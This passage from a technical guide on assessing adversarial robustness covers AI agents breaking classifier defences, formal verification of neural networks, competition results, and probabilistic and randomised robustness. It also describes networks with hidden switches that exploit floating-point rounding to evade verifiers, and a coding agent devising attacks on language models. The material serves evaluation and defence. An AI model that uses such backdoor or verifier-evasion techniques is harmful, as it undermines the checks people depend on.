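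In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defence. AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can do this tuning. Each agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and an epsilon, and succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

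In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent broke 11 of the 51 real defences. It got 31 of them to run in a form it could attack and obtained gradients from 22. Its one-step attack then succeeded on 13 and its PGD attack on 11. Many of the failures thus came from difficult code and are weak evidence that the defences are robust. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. An attempt cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

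By July 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) had reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model it names, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. Breaking a defence in this benchmark does not always refute the original paper, because the benchmark's version of the defence may be simplified or use poor settings.

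Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for a fixed program such as AutoAttack, but AI agents can already do some of the tuning that once required an expert. *Claudini* (2026), in which a coding agent devised stronger attacks on language models, argues that surviving such a search should be the minimum requirement for any credible claim about a defence. It would be sensible to add this requirement to a criterion for image classifiers too, and at a few dollars per attempt, cost is no longer a good reason to omit it.

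### Dating and reopening a verdict

When the attacks find too few witnesses and there are no certificates, the verdict is undetermined, even if the attacks passed their checks well. The evidence behind two undetermined verdicts can still differ greatly. Outsiders have been attacking adversarial training since 2017 without overturning it. A new defence that only its developers have attacked has much weaker evidence behind it, given how many such defences later failed. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they studied, but they chose them for variety, so the result doesn't give a general failure rate. It does show that publication at a leading conference is poor evidence of robustness.

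The verdict should be dated and should list the attacks, with their versions, settings and computing time, and the people who ran them. A later reader can work out what evidence is still needed from wording such as "undetermined on 1 December 2026: 340 of 1,000 images have witnesses under the attacks listed", but not from "no attack found".

An assessor should reopen an undetermined verdict when someone submits new witnesses, when a check reveals a fault in one of the old attacks, or when a new attack does much better on similar classifiers. Because attackers improve without announcing it, the criterion should set a date for a retest, perhaps a year ahead, even if none of these things happens. RobustBench similarly aims to list the best known robust accuracy for each classifier and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack warns that its figure may be too high.

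Better attacks can change a verdict only from undetermined to vulnerable. They can't overturn a verdict of vulnerable that rests on enough valid witnesses, or a verdict of robust that rests on certificates. In the imaginary report on 1,000 images, the classifier was undetermined at 4/255, with 340 witnesses, 310 certificates, and 350 images that had neither. Suppose a new attack succeeds on 180 of those 350. The old witnesses still count, so the total rises to 520, which passes the threshold of 500 and changes the verdict to vulnerable. This holds even if the new attack fails on all 340 images where the old attacks succeeded.

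## Showing robustness with a certificate

Showing that a classifier is robust requires a certificate that covers the whole perturbation set. To produce one, a verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin, the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label, that holds for every permitted input. If the bound is above zero, the classifier assigns the correct label to every input in the set. This kind of certificate is deterministic, whereas certificates from randomised smoothing rely on random samples and hold only with a stated high probability.

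### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

Neurons are the small units of calculation that make up a neural network. Many networks use neurons that apply ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a network with two inputs and two such neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
margin = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

For the original input (0.5, 0.3), the neurons give 0.2 and 0.8. The margin is 0.5, so the classifier is right. The attacker can change each input by up to epsilon.

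Interval bounds, the simplest method of certification, replace each number with a range. If epsilon is 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The difference x₁ − x₂ is therefore at least 0, and the sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.6. The margin is at least 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Because this bound is positive, these few additions certify every input in the ranges.

If epsilon is 0.2, the difference can fall to −0.2, which makes h₁ 0, and the sum can fall to 0.4. The lower limit on the margin is then 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the method can't certify the classifier, even though the classifier is robust here. Interval bounds add the lowest value of each neuron even if no single input produces both. The sum reaches 0.4 only at (0.3, 0.1), where h₁ is 0.2 and the margin is 0.1. For every input in this set, h₁ + h₂ equals x₁ plus the larger of x₁ and x₂, which is at least 2 × 0.3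 = 0.6, so the true minimum margin is 0.1.

If epsilon is 0.3, the interval limit is −0.3, and this time the attacker can succeed. The input (0.2, 0.2) is a witness because it is within the set and gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.4 and a margin of −0.1.

### Soundness and completeness

A sound verifier never certifies an input that isn't robust. Interval bounds are sound in exact arithmetic, because the calculated limit is never higher than the true minimum. A complete verifier can determine whether any input is robust, given enough time. Interval bounds are not complete, because they give a negative limit at both 0.2 and 0.3, although the classifier is robust at 0.2 and vulnerable at 0.3. An assessor with no other evidence has to report "undetermined" for both. The witness then shows that the classifier is vulnerable at 0.3, but showing that it is robust at 0.2 requires a better proof.

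Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) use a weaker definition of "complete", which requires only that the verifier certify every robust input. They point out that an ordinary attack meets this definition if it reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example. Completeness in this sense is therefore of little use unless the verifier is also sound, since such an attack would have certified many of the defences that later attacks broke.

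### Lipschitz margins and linear relaxations

The Lipschitz method that Brau and colleagues describe uses a number, L, that limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a valid L quickly. In the small network, changing both inputs by 1 changes the sum or the difference by at most 2, and adding the two neurons can double that, so this gives L = 4. The classifier is therefore robust for any epsilon below 0.5/4 = 0.125. The smallest valid L is 2, which would give the true limit of 0.25, but for large networks the smallest L is usually impractical to calculate. The method is fast because, once L is known, certifying another input takes only its margin and one division.

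A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines that stay on one side of it. At an epsilon of 0.2, the input to h₂ is always positive, so h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The input to h₁ can have either sign, but h₁ is never less than x₁ − x₂. Substituting this line gives

margin ≥ (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − 0.5 ≥ 0.1

and the classifier is certified. The relaxation succeeds because it keeps track of x₂, which cancels out, while interval bounds forget that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

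The choice of line matters, because the line h₁ ≥ 0 is also valid but gives −0.1 again. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit. α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers, searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Method | Limit at epsilon 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.3 | Certifies every epsilon below |
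|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, with L = 4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.125 |
| Interval bounds | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| Linear relaxation, slope 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.25 |

The relaxation is exact here only because the margin adds h₁. If the margin subtracted h₁, the verifier would need a line above the ReLU. At an epsilon of 0.2, the lowest such line rises from 0 to 0.6 as x₁ − x₂ goes from −0.2 to 0.6. It is 0.15 above the ReLU at the point where the ReLU bends. In a large network, many such gaps can add up and make the lower limit useless.

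### Exact search by branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a problem that a fast method can't solve into smaller ones that it can. At an epsilon of 0.2, x₂ ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. The verifier can cut this range into five strips, each 0.08 wide, and apply interval bounds to each. In the lowest strip, x₂ is between 0.10 and 0.18, so the difference is at least 0.12, the sum is at least 0.40, and the margin is at least 0.02. The lower bounds on the margin in the other strips are 0.02, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.22. All five are positive, so interval bounds alone certify the classifier, although they failed when applied to the whole range at once.

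Cutting up the inputs works when there are few of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each one just once would create 2^3072 pieces. For larger networks, verifiers usually divide the problem by whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. In the small network, this gives two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₁ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1.
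- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Since x₂ is larger than x₁, this is more than 2x₁ − 0.5, so it also exceeds 0.1.

The verifier must use the condition x₁ < x₂ in its bound for the second case. Otherwise the sum could again be as low as 0.4, and the limit would return to −0.1. α,β-CROWN includes these conditions in its linear bounds.

The search is complete because a network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2^n cases, and the network is linear in each. But 2^n grows very quickly with n. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all.

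The SAT ReLU test set turns 100 logic formulas, with up to 100 variables each, into networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies its formula. Four verifiers gave the right answer for all 100 networks, which shows that problems from an NP-complete family can still be manageable at a useful size.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems. The table shows the four highest-ranked of the 13 tools, along with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

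| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then tries linear relaxations, without any branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. An assessor can therefore find most counterexamples with little computation, but most proofs on these problems need a branching search, which takes much more. Vibecheck came second, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent, so building a capable verifier no longer takes a large team.

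The winner settled 94% of the problems, but this rate doesn't apply to networks in general, because the participants vote on which problem sets to include and the creators of several sets removed the easy cases. The largest network, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was in some ways one of the easier ones. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of them allowed the attacker to change only a single pixel. It settled 160 of 200 problems on two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. It settled only 123 of 200 on two vision transformers, a newer design, although these networks had fewer than 80,000 parameters and epsilon was only 1/255.

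The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier will finish. The number of neurons whose input can be positive or negative matters too. One of the competition's problem sets comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more of these neurons while computing the same function. The rewritten network is harder to verify but no easier or harder to fool. This is another reason not to treat a verifier's timeout as evidence for or against robustness.

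False counterexamples are easier to detect than false proofs. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check for a proof, so they reject one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. It may have been better at these problems, or it may have been unsound. The organisers counted ten of its answers on other problems as wrong, which is a reason to doubt these proofs.

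The problem set SoundnessBench addresses this weakness by hiding counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them. SuperSimple's attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Ladner and colleagues suggest a more general remedy as a long-term goal: requiring verifiers to output proofs that others can check. Until then, an assessor can run a second verifier written by a different team.

The organisers also tightened their rules for counterexamples in 2026. Under the earlier rules, an input could lie slightly outside the permitted set, so two tools could both be judged correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. The input must now lie exactly within the set. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

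### Certified accuracy on standard tests

A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because inputs without certificates may also be robust. The competition report gives figures for six networks trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs with 200 labels.

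| Images and L-infinity epsilon | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
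| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The last column matters when comparing networks. At 2/255, the standard network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's is between 60.28% and 74.61%, depending on how many of the unsettled images are robust. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could still be more robust.

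These figures also show that the rewritten version of CERT/CC's 2020 statement is false of the standard network at 8/255. Under that version, a CIFAR-10 classifier is vulnerable if at least half of its correctly labelled test images have witnesses at 8/255. The network labels 5,719 images correctly and has certificates for 3,549 of them, or 62%, so fewer than half can have witnesses. Because the network was trained with gradient descent, the broader claim that the statement holds for every CIFAR-10 network trained with gradient descent is also false.

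Making the network certifiable reduces its accuracy on unattacked images, about 43% of which it mislabels. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's collection mislabels only 6.4% of unattacked images and keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. A better attack could lower that 75.28%, but no attack within the permitted set could bring the certified network's accuracy below 35%, provided the proofs hold for the network as deployed.

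Certified training calculates bounds during training and adjusts the weights to improve them. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that interval bounds currently give the best results here, even though they are loose. Training can favour networks for which the intervals are tight. Newer methods combine this goal with adversarial training, and a setting controls how much ordinary accuracy the network loses.

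Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods across this trade-off instead of comparing one setting of each. The newer methods were better at 2/255, but the older ones were still competitive at 8/255, where progress had been marginal since interval-based training began. The team also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When the team tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. A certificate for a test image remains valid either way, but certified accuracy tuned on the test set overstates what to expect on new images.

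Verification takes a lot of computing time. Checking the CIFAR-10 networks selected for one method at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs. A criterion can therefore use a fairly short time limit for comparing networks and a longer one when the verdict depends on images left undecided.

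### When the deployed network computes something else

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because the format can't store 2^24 + 1. In the 64-bit format it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on the hardware and software.

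Rounding inside the verifier is one source of false certificates. Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network to trigger numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers use. Szász and colleagues tried this network on a range of verifiers, and three failed to detect its hidden behaviour.

A certificate can also be wrong because the verifier's computation doesn't match the running network's. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents efficient ways to find inputs that prove two verifiers unsound. According to Szász and colleagues, this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision.

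Szász and colleagues went further and hid a switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. The switch is a neuron that calculates a sum like those above, and the result changes the network's behaviour. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another had 0.11% accuracy when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten, with the same graphics processor and software in both cases.

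The team ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them missed the switch that responded to precision and the hardest of three switches that responded to the order of addition, though all caught the easiest of the three. The hardest switch did not activate in any of the eight environments the team tried. The team argues that a verifier should detect it anyway, because listing every order a complex system might use is impractical.

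Someone has to build such a network on purpose. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, so the main risk is to inputs certified with a tiny margin. Requiring the proved margin to exceed a small allowance for rounding removes most of that risk. The allowance doesn't help if the network's supplier might be an attacker, because a hidden switch can change the output by any amount. In that case, the deployed system should always add numbers in the same order, and the verifier should use the same order, precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as a promising alternative.

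For each certificate, an assessor should therefore record:

- the network file, the original input, the distance measure and epsilon;
- the verifier's version, settings and time limit, and whether a second verifier agreed;
- the lower limit it proved for the margin, since 0.1 leaves room for rounding and 0.0000001 may not;
- the precision, software, hardware and group size of both the verifier and the deployed network;
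- the result of attacking the certified input on the deployed system, where a single witness would expose a false certificate.

### What a certificate leaves out

A proof for small changes in pixel values does not cover rotating the image or putting a sticker on it. Verifiers can handle some other kinds of change, but often only in tiny amounts. One VNN-COMP problem set involves slight movements of a camera photographing a room. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the permitted movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

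Another problem set covers text. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and verifiers check the smallest box containing the lists for a set of generated rewordings. A proof covers those rewordings but not necessarily others that people might think of. A counterexample is a list of numbers that may not match any sentence, just as a feature list may not match any working program.

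A certificate also applies only to the original it was computed for. Certificates for 3,549 test images don't cover the next image a product receives, so any claim about new images is a statistical estimate. Networks with a few meaningful inputs are an exception. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. A verifier can check whole ranges of these values without starting from a particular example, and three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems.

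The proof also does not cover the system around the network. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, a report by Sasaki et al. on a companion competition for networks that control physical systems, explains that VNN-COMP tests networks in isolation. In a physical system, each output changes the next input. When an aircraft follows a network's advice to turn, the network then has to advise from a new position, so proving each piece of advice stable does not prove that the flight is safe.

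### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks using formal methods, which are mathematical proof techniques. The three steps are to model the system, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a formal method. The result is "either a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result". These outcomes correspond to verdicts of robust, vulnerable and undetermined.

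The standard uses "stability" for the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. It requires a stability criterion to define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. The property must hold for every input in the stated range, so passing tests on a set of examples is not enough. For the small network, a statement could read, "For all inputs within an L-infinity distance of 0.2 of (0.5, 0.3), the margin is above 0."

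According to the standard, a stability criterion relies on existing knowledge of the expected output. In practice, this brings stability closer to the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's answer with the original input's true label. The word "stability" alone suggests the prediction-change definition, under which a classifier that always gives the same wrong answer is robust.

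The standard requires a fair comparison of two networks to use the same task, range of inputs and objective. This rules out ranking the CIFAR-10 networks certified at 2/255 against those certified at 8/255. The standard also warns that a guarantee for one test input doesn't extend to others. Its clause on stability sets no epsilon, required share of certified inputs or time limit, so two assessors could both follow it and reach different verdicts unless their own criterion fixes these numbers.

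## Handling chance in inputs, classifiers and tests

A deterministic certificate settles whether any permitted change can fool a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. Chance can complicate the assessment in three ways. A product may face random changes, such as dirt on a lens, as well as changes an attacker has chosen. The classifier may add random noise to each input, so that its answers vary. An assessor who relies on random samples might get a different result from another sample.

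### Rare failures under random changes

Probabilistic robustness requires failures to be rare, rather than absent, under a stated distribution of changes. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure it as the probability that the classifier errs on a changed input drawn at random from a distribution around the original. They call this distribution the input model.

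A digital image has finitely many permitted versions, so a uniform distribution over them gives each one some chance of being drawn. A failure probability of exactly zero then means that no adversarial example exists. With continuous inputs, isolated adversarial examples could remain even if the probability is zero. The measure also depends on how an error is defined. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* uses the prediction-change definition, while most newer work compares the prediction with the true label.

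The three-pixel classifier that PGD fooled in two steps shows how far random and worst-case results can differ. The worst permitted change lowered its lead for "cat" from 0.3 to −0.05. A random change causes an error only if it comes close to this worst case in all three pixels. If each pixel changes by a uniformly random amount between −0.05 and 0.05, an error occurs in about 0.26% of cases, or 1 in 384. The classifier would therefore pass a criterion that tolerates errors on 1% of random changes but fail one that tolerates no adversarial examples.

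The difference grows with the number of inputs. For example, a linear classifier might give equal weight to 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who changes every value in the harmful direction by the maximum allowed lowers the lead by 96 times the typical (root-mean-square) effect of uniform random noise within the same limits, because random changes mostly cancel out. If a tenth of the attacker's reduction is enough to cause an error, the noise causes an error less than once in a billion billion tries.

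Rare failures are hard to find by random sampling. If one permitted change in a million causes an error, the probability that 1,000 random trials find such a change is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1%. A 95% chance of finding one requires about 3 million trials, whereas a directed attack may find one in a few steps.

Webb and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures with multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, the program might draw 1,000 random changes to an input and keep the 100 that bring the classifier closest to an error. It copies these and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy further from an error than the level already reached. Then it again keeps the closest tenth. If it reaches errors after six rounds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

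The method also produces the inputs that caused the errors, and each of these is a witness if it lies in the perturbation set. If the estimate falls below a preset threshold, the program stops and returns zero. This is weaker evidence than a witness, because it means only that errors are estimated to be too rare to matter. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter decided against using the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) because it appeared to lack formal guarantees that hold with high probability.

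### Measured results on the two requirements

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks by different methods and tested them against both random noise and attacks. The table shows three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The noise figures are the average share of an image's noisy versions that the network still labels correctly, counting only images it labels correctly without noise. The attack figures are based on all test images.

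| Training | Accuracy without noise or attack | Uniform noise up to 0.03 | Uniform noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

Noise of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 steps in a pixel value. An assessor who tested only with noise of this size would see little difference between the networks, though attacks defeat two of them completely. Adversarial training improved both measures, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods against random noise. The training also lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 percentage points, as the first column shows.

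That loss of accuracy is the main argument for accepting rare failures. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that worst-case training makes a classifier overcompensate for a few rare changes. They set a tolerance, ρ, and count an input as robust if at most that share of random changes causes an error. For a simple model with two bell-shaped clusters of data, they prove that the accuracy lost by meeting this requirement shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows, for any fixed ρ above zero, but remains if ρ is zero. As in the linear example, a random change in a space with many dimensions hardly moves an input in any one direction, so ignoring even a tiny share of changes excludes the harmful ones.

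An attacker would choose the changes that cause errors. Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to keep the correct label under most random changes, at an epsilon of 8/255. It classified 93.82% of test images correctly without an attack, and 88.55% of test images kept the correct label under at least 99% of random changes. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was 0.71%. A PGD-trained network scored 84.38%, 82.32% and 47.07% on the same measures.

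Even the ranking of networks against random noise depends on which images the assessor counts. Robey and colleagues counted all test images, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider this a mistake and count only images that the network labels correctly without noise. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests with a tolerance of 1%, the PGD-trained network passed on 98.01% of these images and a network trained by Robey and colleagues' method passed on 92.56%. Multiplying each figure by the network's ordinary accuracy gives the share of all test images on which it passed. That share is about 82% for the PGD-trained network and 83% for the other, so the order reverses.

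### When rare failures are acceptable

If nobody is choosing the inputs, a failure probability is more useful than a worst-case verdict. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions and that practical networks are unlikely to meet stricter requirements. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly make some errors, so a manufacturer deciding whether to use it needs to know its error rate, which can't be determined from a single counterexample.

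Faults and wear are also a realistic concern for medical images. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two networks that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. The smaller network classified 90.68% of clean images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was only 40.20% under random motion blur and 66.03% when images were out of focus. The larger network was more accurate on clean images and more robust to poor focus, at 72.32%, but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.74%.

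A hospital could use such results to decide which equipment faults to guard against. The results are less useful for predicting how often the network will fail at that hospital, because the researchers adapted the types of corruption from general computer vision. Predicting that would require measuring how much blur the hospital's own equipment produces, and how often.

A probabilistic criterion must therefore specify the noise distribution, just as a worst-case criterion must specify epsilon. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept the correct label on 47.07% of noisy versions when the noise was uniform with a radius of 0.12, but on only 29.79% when it was Laplace noise with the same stated radius. The network would meet a 40% requirement under uniform noise but not under Laplace noise.

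The word "vulnerability" can also mislead. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses "probabilistic vulnerability" for the chance that a random change causes an error. By this measure, the vulnerability of the ordinary network in the first table is only 2.36% at a radius of 0.03, although AutoAttack fools it on every image. The paper's training method deliberately gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, and the method's scaling constant is 1, the example with the higher loss gets about an eighth of the total weight. This makes sense for reducing average failures, but a lower probabilistic vulnerability is not evidence that the classifier is harder for an attacker to fool.

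The worst-case criterion is the right one when an adversary can choose the change. If a product faces both faults and attackers, an assessor needs a verdict on each. A worst-case certificate also covers random changes within the same set, because a classifier with no errors in that set has a failure probability of zero.

### Classifiers that answer at random

Some defences add fresh random noise to every input before classifying it, so the same image may get the right label on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that such a classifier has no fixed set of adversarial examples. The paper instead defines a success rate for the attacker, using a game against the classifier.

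The chance of seeing at least one error depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of causing an error, the chance of at least one error in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Chance of an error per attempt | In 10 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.0% |

Two assessors could measure the same 1% chance of error per attempt and reach different verdicts, because one assumed a single attempt and the other assumed hundreds. A criterion therefore has to specify the number of attempts. For example, it could count an input as a witness if submitting it up to 300 times has at least a 5% chance of producing an error, which corresponds to about 0.017% per attempt.

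Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker can succeed by resubmitting the same file, without improving it or knowing anything about the model.

They compare a random classifier with a version that uses the same noise every time. Suppose the random classifier has a 99% chance of labelling each of 100 images correctly. With one attempt per image, both versions get about 99 right. After 300 attempts per image, the random version will have mislabelled about 95 of them at least once. The fixed version still gets the same 99 right, because it gives an image the same label every time.

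Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each test image through the network and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Larger votes made the answers vary less, but even with 100 copies per vote, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one as the number of attempts rose.

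The case against randomness assumes, as Lucas and colleagues state, that querying the model is "cheap and not risky". If an email service suspends an account after three suspicious attachments, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds only about 3% of the time. Limiting attempts therefore restores some of the protection. The limit has to cover all of an attacker's accounts together, and it doesn't stop a large group of attackers who try once each. Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness makes some query-based attacks harder, because the attacker gets noisy answers while searching for a better input.

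Making repeated submissions give the same answer does not always help. If a service chooses its noise based on the file, an identical file always gets identical noise, but an attacker can change one pixel to get a new draw of noise.

*Humanity's First Exam*, a test by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), shows how single-try accuracy can hide unreliable answers even when nobody is attacking the system. It gives language models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. When one success in several tries was enough, they reached 100%. An attacker who can try many times benefits from this unreliability, because a single error is enough for the attack to succeed.

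### Testing a random classifier fairly

Repeated attempts can also mislead an assessor. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) presents a randomised classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. The classifier will probably reject even an unaltered image at least once if it receives the image often enough. An assessor who runs 20 attacks on each image and counts any failure as a success for the attacker may therefore be measuring the classifier's ordinary unreliability. To avoid this, the paper keeps the noise fixed during a series of attacks and reports the probability of a correct answer separately. An assessor could also submit the unaltered images equally often to measure how many errors occur without an attack.

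The opposite mistake is to credit the classifier with robustness when its randomness has only made a weak attack fail. Carlini and colleagues recommend first switching the randomness off by fixing one draw. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault. Once it works, the assessor can reintroduce the randomness gradually and check that the success rate falls. The final attack should look for an input that causes errors across many draws, since that input is likely to work on a new draw too. A moderate number of draws is often enough, even if the number of possible draws is enormous.

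Lucas and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy under attack depended on how much its noise varied. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Under one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks, the random version was 88% accurate. Accuracy was 67% when the defence used the same noise every time, and 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns. Three patterns were enough to match the random version's accuracy.

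They conclude, fairly, that most of the protection comes from the noise removal. But the drop from 88% to 67% is large, and the experiment doesn't show what caused it. With only three known patterns, an attacker faces very little uncertainty, and an attack that averaged over all three might have done much better. The 88% may therefore be partly due to the changing noise disrupting the particular attack used. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a fixed version, which would at least reveal such gaps.

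### What error-free trials prove

Suppose an assessor submits an input to a random classifier 3,000 times and sees no errors. The true chance of an error may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

If the true error rate were above 0.1%, a run with no errors would have happened less than 5% of the time. This is a one-sided binomial bound at 95% confidence. For larger numbers of trials, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

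The same calculation works for random changes to an input, provided the trials are independent and drawn from the stated distribution. It can't show that a classifier is robust to an attacker who chooses the change.

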